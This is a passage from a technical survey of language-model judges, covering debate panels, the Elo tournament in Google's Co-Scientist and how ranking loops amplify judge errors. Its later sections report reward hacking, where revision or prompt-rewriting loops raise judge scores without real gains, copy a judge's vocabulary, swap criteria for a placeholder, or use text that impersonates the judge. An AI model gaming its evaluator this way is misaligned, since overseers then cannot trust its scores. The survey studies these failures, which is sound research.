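Unlike advocates, judges debate to correct one another's initial verdicts on an output. The process resembles peer debate, except that the answer is a judgement. ChatEval, an early system, gave judges different personas and had them discuss responses. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), this improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single judge.

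*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses seven copies of one model. Each copy gives a verdict, reads the discussion so far and responds again. The debate ends when all seven agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, a majority vote decides.

Debate was more accurate than a vote by seven independent judges in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, less accurate in six and equally accurate in one. The average gain was only 0.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the results, including the largest gain and the largest loss.

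| Model and benchmark | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, JudgeBench | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Gemini, the strongest of the models, gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error. Debate also used more computation.

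#### Stopping when the panel settles

The researchers reduced this cost with a stopping rule. Let *S*_t be the number of correct judges on a question after round *t*, out of *k*. The rule describes how *S*_t varies across a benchmark's questions with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions:

*S*_t ~ *w* BB(*k*, α₁, β₁) + (1 − *w*) BB(*k*, α₂, β₂)

A beta-binomial distribution gives the number of successes when the chance of success itself varies. Two of them can represent questions that most of the panel gets right and questions that most of it gets wrong, with *w* as the weight on the first. After fitting the mixture, the program compares the estimated distribution of judge accuracy with the one from the previous round:

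*D*_t = max |*F*_t − *F*_{t−1}|

*F*_t is the share of the distribution at or below each level of accuracy, and *D*_t is the largest gap between the two curves. Debate stops once *D*_t has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. Debates stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than with the full ten rounds.

But applying the rule requires knowing how many judges are correct, which requires an answer key. A system without one could choose the number of rounds using labeled examples, then use that number on similar tasks. A stable panel also isn't necessarily accurate. On JudgeBench, by round two, most panels had moved towards having all seven judges right or all seven wrong.

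#### What the proof assumes

Hu, Tan and colleagues also prove that debate beats a vote on the judges' first verdicts, under several assumptions. Each task must have one correct underlying interpretation, which makes a right verdict more likely than any other interpretation does. The task must also fit that interpretation best, and no judge may rule that interpretation out from the start. The judges' responses must be independent given an interpretation, and at least one judge's first response must fit the correct interpretation better than any other.

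Independence is doubtful for seven copies of one model that read each other's arguments. The last assumption may not be enough either. In the paper's theoretical model, a judge updates its belief by multiplying the evidence from all the responses, so six arguments for the same wrong interpretation could outweigh one good argument for the right one. Debate's six losses to voting are another reason not to treat the theorem as a guarantee for real panels.

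#### Agreement and diversity

Carro and colleagues found signs of the same problem in panels that discussed a debate after reading it. They told some judges to hold a false general belief, so accuracy began near 50%. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges changed their verdict, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

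With discussion, the accuracy of seven judges drawn from several models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of seven copies of Sonnet fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed panel also had different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing models. People who had read a debate were about as accurate before discussion (63.0%) as after it (62.2%).

Adding a critic doesn't necessarily make a panel less biased. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a critic read a judge's verdict and tried to offer a different one, and the judge then made the final decision. The judge's biases grew sharply after the first exchange and stayed high in later rounds.

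### Debate in a tournament match

In a tournament, a debate can add information that a direct comparison lacks, such as an input that makes a program fail. Debate should help most when the decisive flaw is hard to see even with the two candidates side by side.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested how a critic affects selection. A weak judge scored solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the system returned the highest-scoring one. On a set of programming questions, choosing from more solutions lowered accuracy because the judge increasingly favoured convincing wrong ones. Showing the judge a critique of each solution prevented this decline. Choosing the most effective of several critiques brought almost no further improvement.

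The researchers also tried giving the generator as many extra tokens as the longest debates used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but not on formal proofs, where the generator needed the extra tokens to reason. The experiment covered only 28 questions and scored solutions separately, so the benefit in a pairwise match could differ.

A match in which two debaters make three statements each takes seven model calls, including the verdict, while a direct comparison takes one. A knockout among 16 candidates therefore needs 105 calls instead of 15, and the later prompts in each match are longer because they contain the earlier statements. Writing one critique of each candidate and reusing it in every match would take 31 calls. Most of the gain in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from the first critique, so that version is sensible to try before a full debate. A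 system can also reserve debates for the most important matches, as Google's Co-Scientist does with its top-ranked hypotheses.

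## Ratings that steer revision: Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament that compares research hypotheses in pairs and gives each one an Elo rating. It then revises the highest-rated hypotheses and enters the revisions in the same tournament. Google first described the system in February 2025, and Nature published a longer account by Gottweis and colleagues in May 2026. Every agent in that account ran on Gemini 2.0, so the generator and the judge were the same model with different prompts.

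### From a research goal to a first rating

A scientist starts a run by writing a goal in ordinary language, and can add constraints, preferences and background reading, including hundreds of papers. One goal was to find drugs that had no preclinical evidence for treating acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, but might work against it. The system's proposals included KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α.

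Co-Scientist first turns the scientist's goal into a set of criteria. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. The judge uses these criteria in the tournament, so how the scientist words the goal affects which hypotheses win.

The Generation agent then writes the first hypotheses. It can search the web and build on the papers it finds, or simulate a discussion among experts. It can also list assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true, and combine them into a hypothesis. In later rounds, it looks for areas the existing hypotheses don't cover.

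Next, the Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review without tools discards ideas that are clearly flawed or already known. The remaining ideas get a full review with a literature search. In a deeper check, the agent breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and judges each separately. If one is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a revision could repair the error. The agent can also simulate the proposed experiment step by step to look for ways it could fail.

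For KIRA6, the review found that researchers had already studied IRE1α in AML but had not tried this compound. It rated the idea's novelty as moderate.

### Matches between similar ideas

Each new hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. The Ranking agent chooses the pairs and gives priority to new and top-ranked hypotheses. It is also more likely to pair similar hypotheses, using a Proximity agent's similarity map. Gottweis and colleagues found that similar hypotheses tended to have similar quality scores, so this rule should produce many close matches, which are the most informative for a rating system.

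The model compares two lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn and names the better one. For top-ranked hypotheses, it holds a debate over several turns. In the prompt that Gottweis and colleagues give for these debates, one model simulates a panel of experts who discuss both hypotheses and then choose between them. Unlike the advocates in judged debate, who each defend one side, these experts have no side to defend, but they all share the same model's knowledge and biases.

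A good new hypothesis can take a while to reach the top. Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1400, and K is 32. The winner's rating rises to about 1224 and the loser's falls to about 1376, so the winner is still about 150 points behind. Giving new hypotheses more matches shortens this delay.

### How the results affect the next ideas

The Evolution agent works on the top-ranked hypotheses. It can look for weaknesses in a hypothesis and search papers for ways to fix them, make the idea more practical, or simplify it to make it easier to test. It can also combine the best parts of several top-ranked hypotheses. Another prompt has it write a hypothesis unlike the existing ones, which makes it less likely that the whole pool becomes variations on one early winner.

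A revised hypothesis enters as a new competitor and has to win its own matches, while the original stays in the pool and keeps its rating. Gottweis and colleagues chose this design to protect good hypotheses from bad revisions. Peer debate lacks this protection because an agent's new answer replaces its old one. In Co-Scientist, a good hypothesis that loses its early matches stays in the pool, but it is less likely to be developed further because the Evolution agent concentrates on the top-ranked hypotheses.

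The tournament also affects the agents' instructions. A Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises recurring patterns, such as a weakness that many losing ideas share. The system appends this summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. The model's weights do not change, so this learning happens only through the added text.

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a search for drugs against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. A drug for ALS has to pass from the blood into the brain. If 90% of reviews include the fact that a candidate cannot do this, a useless drug may still get through in the other 10%. Once the problem is in the summary, every later review should include a check for it. The Generation agent uses the summary selectively, to avoid writing hypotheses that merely satisfy earlier criticisms.

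OpenDeepThink, the system by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, also reuses the judge's reasons, but it applies them to the candidates the judge compared. Co-Scientist's summary is more general and goes to agents working on unrelated hypotheses. This spreads useful lessons faster, along with any mistaken ones.

A Supervisor agent keeps statistics on the tournament, including whether new ideas or revisions of old ones have been doing better, and uses them to decide which agents to run next. The ratings can therefore shift computation towards whichever way of producing hypotheses the judge has favoured so far.

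During a run, scientists can change the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own ideas in the tournament. At the end, they receive the ranked list and an overview of the leading research directions. In the main AML study, an expert needed less than an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the results and choose what to test.

### Ratings on questions with known answers

To test whether higher-rated answers are better, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA, the science questions that Chen and colleagues used to test knockouts. Answers with higher Elo ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about correctness, at least on questions like these.

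The result is weaker evidence for the tournament as a way of choosing answers. The baseline was the average accuracy of 32 Gemini 2.0 answers per question, which estimates how well a single attempt does. Gottweis and colleagues did not report a majority vote over those answers, so it is unclear whether the tournament beat one. In Guan and Du's experiments, a tournament with a generic judging question often did not beat a majority vote.

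Exam answers are also easier to judge than research hypotheses, because a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that a careful reader could find. A hypothesis can be consistent with everything in the literature and still be false, and comparing its text with that of another hypothesis would not reveal this.

### What a rising rating shows

For research hypotheses, most of the evidence comes from the system's own ratings. Gottweis and colleagues collected 203 research goals that people had entered by early February 2025, mostly in biomedicine. For each goal, they sorted the hypotheses by when the system produced them and split them into ten equal groups. They recorded the highest rating in each group and the average of its ten highest. On average across the goals, both figures rose from the earliest group to the latest. On a subset of 15 difficult goals, the ratings did not appear to level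 off.

The rise in Elo ratings shows that the judge tended to prefer the best later hypotheses to the best earlier ones. Because the ratings are relative, it cannot show that the whole pool got better. The preference is probably genuine. The groups were equal in size, so later groups did not have higher maximum ratings simply because they contained more hypotheses. Later hypotheses also had less time to climb from 1200, which would have made the increase look smaller.

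The judge could favor later hypotheses because they are better, or because the loop has adapted them to the judge's biases. The Evolution agent adds detail and supporting literature to the ideas that won, and the Meta-review agent gives the other agents feedback on what came up repeatedly in earlier matches. If the judge overrates detail, the system will produce more detailed hypotheses and give them higher ratings.

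Even a small bias in the judge could make the ratings show steady progress when the hypotheses are not improving. Suppose that each revision only adds detail, without making the hypothesis any more likely to be true, and that the judge prefers the more detailed version in 60% of matches. Each revision would then settle about 70 Elo points above the version before it. After five revisions, the gap would be about 350 points, and the Elo formula would predict that the latest version beats the original 88% of the time.

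The system uses Elo ratings to choose which hypotheses to revise, and the revisions compete before the same judge, so the system selects for whatever earns a high rating. Gottweis and colleagues point out that Elo is not the direct optimisation target, which is true in the sense that they did not train the model to raise its ratings. They also acknowledge that the system awards the ratings itself, without an independent measure of quality.

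The same limitation applies to the comparisons with other models and with experts, because the judge was part of the system being tested. Seven biomedical experts wrote the 15 difficult goals, and the tournament for those goals also included answers from five other models and the experts' own best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually had the highest ratings, though OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive and used much less computation. When Co-Scientist revised the experts' guesses, the guesses' ratings rose too.

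### Experts and other judges

The best answer to this objection is that the experts also preferred Co-Scientist when they did not know which system had written each answer. For 11 of the goals they had written, they ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist, OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0 from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, and the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues argue that these preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings.

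The lead is very small. If experts had no preference among the four systems, each system's average rank would be 2.5. Co-Scientist averaged 2.36 over 11 goals, so its ranks added up to 26 instead of 27.5. If experts had ranked it one place lower on two of the goals, its average would have been worse than 2.5. Random rankings would produce a result at least this good nearly 40% of the time.

The experts also compared outputs from different systems, so their rankings could show that Co-Scientist was better than o1, but not that its hypotheses improved as the ratings rose. To test that, experts would have to compare early and late hypotheses from the same run without knowing which was which.

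Four language models, two Gemini models and two from OpenAI, also ranked the systems' outputs on all 15 goals, and all four put Co-Scientist first on average. The OpenAI judges preferred Co-Scientist to o1, OpenAI's own model, so a preference for their own family's writing cannot explain their choice. The four judges' agreement does less to rule out biases that most models share, such as a preference for long and detailed answers. Gottweis and colleagues consider these evaluations too small for reliable conclusions.

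### What the separate agents contribute

The Nature paper also includes ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure its contribution. The table shows the results of ablating the literature search in reviews, the Meta-review agent's summary, and the Evolution agent's revisions. AUC measures how well the reviews separate correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

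| Part | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Novelty score for ideas already published, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Literature search | Correctness score for the same ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 |
| Literature search | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review summary | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review summary | AUC on a data set built for the test | 0.521 | 0.597 |
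| Revision | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Revision | Quality score for hypotheses, assigned automatically | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The first test gave the clearest result. Its ideas were already in the literature, so they should have scored low on novelty. The Reflection agent rated them as fairly novel without a search tool, but correctly identified them as not novel when it had one. The search gave the agent information it lacked, which asking the same model again could not have provided.

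The evidence for feeding patterns from the tournament back into the prompts is mixed. On the data set built for the test, the summary improved the reviews from close to chance to somewhat above it. On GPQA, the improvement was only 0.005. An AUC of about 0.63 is also low, since it means the reviews score a correct answer above an incorrect one about 63% of the time. The summary in every agent's prompt is partly based on reviews like these.

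Revision raised precision on GPQA by 4.5 percentage points, but Gottweis and colleagues give a 95% interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. An automatic judge assigned the quality score, so its increase has the same weakness as the rising Elo ratings.

In another test, debate ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and was less affected by the order of presentation. This supports the decision to reserve debates for the top-ranked hypotheses, where the differences are smallest and a wrong verdict does the most harm.

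These ablations test individual agents and prompts. None of those described in the paper's methods replaces the ratings with a random choice of which hypotheses to revise. That comparison would show most directly how much the ranking adds to the loop beyond the search, the reviews and the extra attempts.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments on cells test the hypotheses outside the system, but they test the ratings less directly because scientists chose which hypotheses to try.

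For the main AML study, Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Gottweis and colleagues gave 30 of the top-ranked candidates for AML to oncologists, who chose five based on how the drugs might act on the disease. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of AML cells. The other two, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, had little or no effect.

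These candidates already had some evidence for them. A clinical trial had tested binimetinib, a melanoma drug, in AML patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, with limited success. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier, in patients who had not yet been treated. This may be useful, but a drug with a known effect on similar cells is easier to predict than an entirely new candidate.

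The search that produced KIRA6 was harder because it excluded drugs with earlier evidence of activity against AML. Experts reviewed the ranked list and chose three candidates. Two of them, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on the AML cells tested, but KIRA6 worked on some cell types. The table shows its IC50, the concentration needed to reduce cell growth by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

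| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (not AML, used as a control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM |

The result for KG-1a is promising because the control cells needed 18 times as much of the compound. But two of the four AML cell types were less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose that harmed those two would probably harm the control cells more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best against the most primitive, stem-like cancer cells.

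Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly worked better together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some combinations worked less well than expected.

In a study of liver fibrosis (scarring), experts selected three of the top-ranked biological targets. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown models of liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

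A test in microbiology came closer to checking the ranking itself. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This result supports the ranking because the researchers already knew the answer and the system ranked it first, but the test covered only one question.

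The drug tests support the whole process, in which a model proposes and ranks hypotheses and experts choose among the top-ranked ones, but they do not show how much the ranking contributed. The tested drugs all came from the top of the list, so nobody knows whether drugs from the middle would have done worse. The experts' choices may also account for some of the successes. A fairer test of the ratings would randomly select candidates from several parts of the ranking and run the same experiment on all of them.

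Gottweis and colleagues describe the AML experiments as a viability check and warn that success in cells does not guarantee success in animals or patients.

### The successor and a system with laboratory feedback

In August 2026, Google presented an extended version of Co-Scientist in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The original produced only hypotheses and research plans, but this version also takes part in experiments and writes papers. In materials science, it worked with a partly automated reactor to find a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials. The product had the expected layers, but its atomic structure still needs to be confirmed. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the work took 25 rounds of human feedback.

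The extended version also wrote recipes for three thin semiconductors, and all three grew successfully on the first attempt. In biology, its predictions of how engineered bacteria would spread across a dish matched measurements that researchers had not yet published. In computer science, it worked without human direction and designed a way of using extra computation that beat six leading models on two sets of medical questions.

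These results rely much more on outside checks than the original evaluation did. Their bearing on pairwise ranking is unclear, because the abstract credits the whole system and does not mention a tournament or Elo ratings, which the new version may have dropped. Google's public description of Co-Scientist two months earlier, *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* (Meares, 2026), still included an "idea tournament" followed by revision of the best ideas.

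Nature presented Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, in the same week as Co-Scientist, according to Nature Asia. The main difference is that Robin's loop includes laboratory tests, while Co-Scientist's hypotheses need testing after its loop has finished (*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, 2026).

Robin proposed two compounds, ripasudil and KL001, for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Laboratory tests confirmed an effect before the loop accepted them. A poor proposal from Robin can still waste an experiment, but a drug that fails in the laboratory does not advance just because its description is convincing. In the Co-Scientist runs that produced the rising ratings, a hypothesis could stay top-rated and be used to guide further revisions without any experiment.

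## How the loop amplifies a judge's blind spots

A ranking loop uses its judge's verdicts repeatedly, to pick the winner, to choose which candidates the generator revises, and sometimes to provide training data. Random errors partly cancel out over many verdicts, but if the judge makes the same mistake every time, each use pushes the outputs further in the same wrong direction.

### Selection when the judge is usually wrong

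If the judge picks the correct candidate in fewer than half of the matches between a correct and an incorrect one, each round of a knockout lowers the share of correct candidates. For example, if 20% of candidates are correct and the judge is right in only 40% of these matches, the share falls to 16.8% after the first round, 14.0% after the second and 11.6% after the third. Picking one of the original candidates at random would be better, since it would give a correct answer 20% of the time.

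When a judge is wrong more often than right, asking it more often makes the result worse. If each verdict has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent verdicts is right only 31.7% of the time. After three rounds, the chance of a correct winner is 6.5%.

| Candidates | Pool contains a correct candidate | Correct winner, one comparison per match | Correct winner, five comparisons per match |
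|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 97% | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 6.4% | 1.8% |

Adding candidates or votes improves results on problems where the judge is usually right, but worsens them where it is usually wrong. A judge's average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a judge is right in 75% of mixed matches on 80 out of 100 problems and in 40% on the other 20, for an average of 68%. As the tournament grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the 80 problems and zero on the other 20, even though a single attempt at those 20 would sometimes be right.

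### A blind spot in an accurate judge

A judge can also be accurate on most pairs within a problem and still have a weakness for one kind of wrong answer. Suppose that 20% of candidates are correct, 70% are obviously wrong, and 10% are wrong but polished. The judge prefers both correct and polished candidates to obviously wrong ones 90% of the time, but it prefers a polished wrong candidate to a correct one 70% of the time. On random mixed pairs from this pool, it is right 82.5% of the time. With one comparison per match, a knockout gives these results:

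| Candidates | Winner is correct | Winner is polished but wrong | Winner is obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 8 | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| 16 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| 64 | 31% | 69% | under 1% |

The early rounds remove the obvious errors, which the judge recognises well. By the sixth round, almost all mixed matches are between a correct candidate and a polished wrong one, and the judge is right in only 31% of them. The judge has not changed, but the tournament has filled the pool with cases that the judge usually gets wrong. Its accuracy on the original pool is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the final.

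### Why a larger search finds larger errors

A larger pool contains more good candidates, but it also contains more candidates that the judge overrates. To see how these effects compare, write the judge's score for a candidate as:

score = *V* + *X*

Here *V* is the candidate's true quality and *X* is the judge's error. A rating from pairwise comparisons can be treated the same way. The winner may have the highest score because its quality is high, because the error favours it, or both. Its expected error is therefore positive even if the errors average zero across the pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value.

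If *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, the winner's expected error among *N* candidates is:

*m*_N × σ_X² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²)

The factor *m*_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The winner's expected gain in quality has the same formula with σ_V² in the numerator. A larger search therefore finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their quality by more.

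This reassuring result depends on the judge's errors being normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the judge makes enormous errors on a few candidates. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains something that makes the judge rate it far above all ordinary candidates, and that the size of this effect varies so widely that quality doesn't affect which of two such candidates wins. The table shows the winner's expected gain in quality over a single answer, in standard deviations, assuming that quality and ordinary errors have equal variance.

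| Candidates | Chance that the pool contains an extreme error | Gain with ordinary errors only | Gain with rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The judge looks almost as good as one without the flaw when there are 100 candidates, but when there are 10,000, the winner is no better than a random answer. In a tournament, the equivalent of an extreme error is a feature that makes a candidate win nearly every match regardless of its other content, such as text that impersonates the judge.

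*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if a score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, optimisation can reach extremely high scores with almost no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality can keep rising. The main theorems cover training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the result also holds, under further conditions, for keeping only outputs with very high scores.

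A judge's errors matter only if they change which candidate wins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the candidates correctly, so choosing from more candidates does no harm.

### Over-optimisation in best-of-N

The standard experiments use a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a score. When the search for high scores exploits the scorer's mistakes instead of improving the answers, researchers call it reward hacking. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a second reward model stood in for human judgement and provided the "gold" score. As the search became more intense, the gold score first rose and then fell, following the formula:

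gain in gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from what the generator normally produces. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the peak for different sizes. For best-of-N, *d* grows slowly, from about 1.4 with 16 candidates to 2.4 with 1,000, so the decline may appear only in very large pools.

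A follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), sampled 8,192 answers per prompt and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. More comparisons improved the reward models, but with strongly diminishing returns. The highest gain in true reward that each model could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%.

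The rise and fall also appears when the true measure is correctness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N on grade-school mathematics first increased with more candidates and then declined. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a theoretical worst case in which the result falls short of the best achievable one by at least 0.17 × ε√*N*, where ε is the typical size of the scorer's error. In that case, four times as many candidates double the minimum loss.

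Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible effects of increasing *N*: quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which one occurs depends on the quality of the highest-scoring candidates. With 10 candidates, the winner's score is on average at the 91st percentile of the generator's outputs, and with 100 it is at the 99th. If outputs in that top range are worse than those scoring just below it, a larger search lowers quality.

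Their theorem that the curve can have at most one turning point is too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles of score and those in the top 1%. The chance of returning a good answer is then 33% with three candidates, 17% with 14 and 63% with 100. A decline after adding candidates therefore doesn't prove that a still larger pool would be worse.

When a language model is the judge, its scores can rise while quality barely improves. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choose among them. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of one raised the judge's approval rate for the selected programs from about 47% to 88%, but raised their pass rate on hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. A judge almost five times as large still overstated the pass rate of the programs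 it selected by 38 percentage points.

A safety filter adds a second set of errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard answers a safety model rejects and then return the remaining answer with the highest reward score. Unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts stay in the pool, and the reward model's mistakes can then give one of them the highest score.

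### Revision towards what the judge rewards

In best-of-N sampling, the judge's weaknesses matter only if the generator happens to produce a candidate that exploits them. Revision makes this more likely because the generator writes each new version to satisfy the judge's comments.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy revised it, for five rounds. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which gave 92 series of revisions per model. Three people rated each version on the same 1–10 scale, without seeing the discussion or more than one version of the same essay.

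With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The human ratings kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Ratings for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first revision or declined towards the end.

The judge's general taste does not explain this gap, because GPT-3.5 scored the same essays close to the human ratings when it had not seen the earlier discussion. The gap was largest when the writer and the judge could see the same three earlier rounds, and it was not statistically significant when one could see more than the other. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now very old, so the study is better evidence that the effect can occur than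 of its size today.

#### Newer tests with research papers

Later experiments have used scientific papers. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers and then revised each one over ten rounds in response to its own reviews. The table shows how the papers' overall scores changed.

| Type of editing | Lower score | Same score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
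| None, reviewed again | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| General improvements | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Any change, including invented results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Cosmetic editing raised scores by only a fifth of a standard deviation. After editing, 36% of papers scored higher, but 27% did so without any edits, so many of the improvements would have happened by chance. Allowing the model to invent results made little difference, partly because it rarely did so. No one rated the edited papers by hand, so some of the increase may have been deserved because the writing was clearer.

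Other results suggest that revision based on a model's reviews can bring real improvement. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), it raised the average score of 30 papers from 5.37 to 6.53, more than revision without reviews did, and a second automated reviewer's scores also rose. The 6.53 is probably too high because it uses the version of each paper that the first reviewer scored highest, and picking the highest of several noisy scores creates another winner's curse. The second reviewer's scores are better evidence, but the two reviewers may share biases because both are language models.

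*LLM-REVal* (2025) also found higher scores after revision, and a manual check of whether revisions to 22 papers had addressed the reviewers' criticisms was consistent with the increase. But the model reviewers also seemed to have a blind spot. They kept rejecting some human-written papers about limitations or risks after several rounds of revision, even though people had given these papers average scores of 4.5 to 6.5 and a major conference had accepted several of them. Revision did not help, apparently because the model reviewers objected to the papers' subject or tone.

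A judge's score can also fail to reflect what is in its review. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers. More than nine in ten language-model reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, compared with about one in ten reviews of the originals. Yet the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some reviewers may have repeated a number without noticing that it was wrong. Either way, a loop that keeps a revision whenever its score rises would be unlikely to reject one for introducing such errors.

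#### Lessons stored in a prompt

The effect can spread further when a loop writes what it has learned into a prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems that reviewed contracts and code while a second model repeatedly rewrote their instructions to improve their scores. One rewrite raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

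In an early prototype, the prompt rewrite replaced all the criteria for rating code with a placeholder. The model then stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder prompt as an improvement. These are individual cases from small test sets, mostly run once, so they don't show how common such failures are.

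An exploit in a single answer affects only that answer, while one in a shared prompt can affect every later answer. Co-Scientist's shared summary of tournament lessons carries the same risk.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Most judges of research ideas see only a written proposal. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether ideas that look better on paper also lead to better research. They took 43 ideas about how to prompt language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and randomly assigned each one to a researcher. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out an idea, then wrote a short paper on the results. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores, out of 10, with the scores other experts had given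 the proposals.

| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

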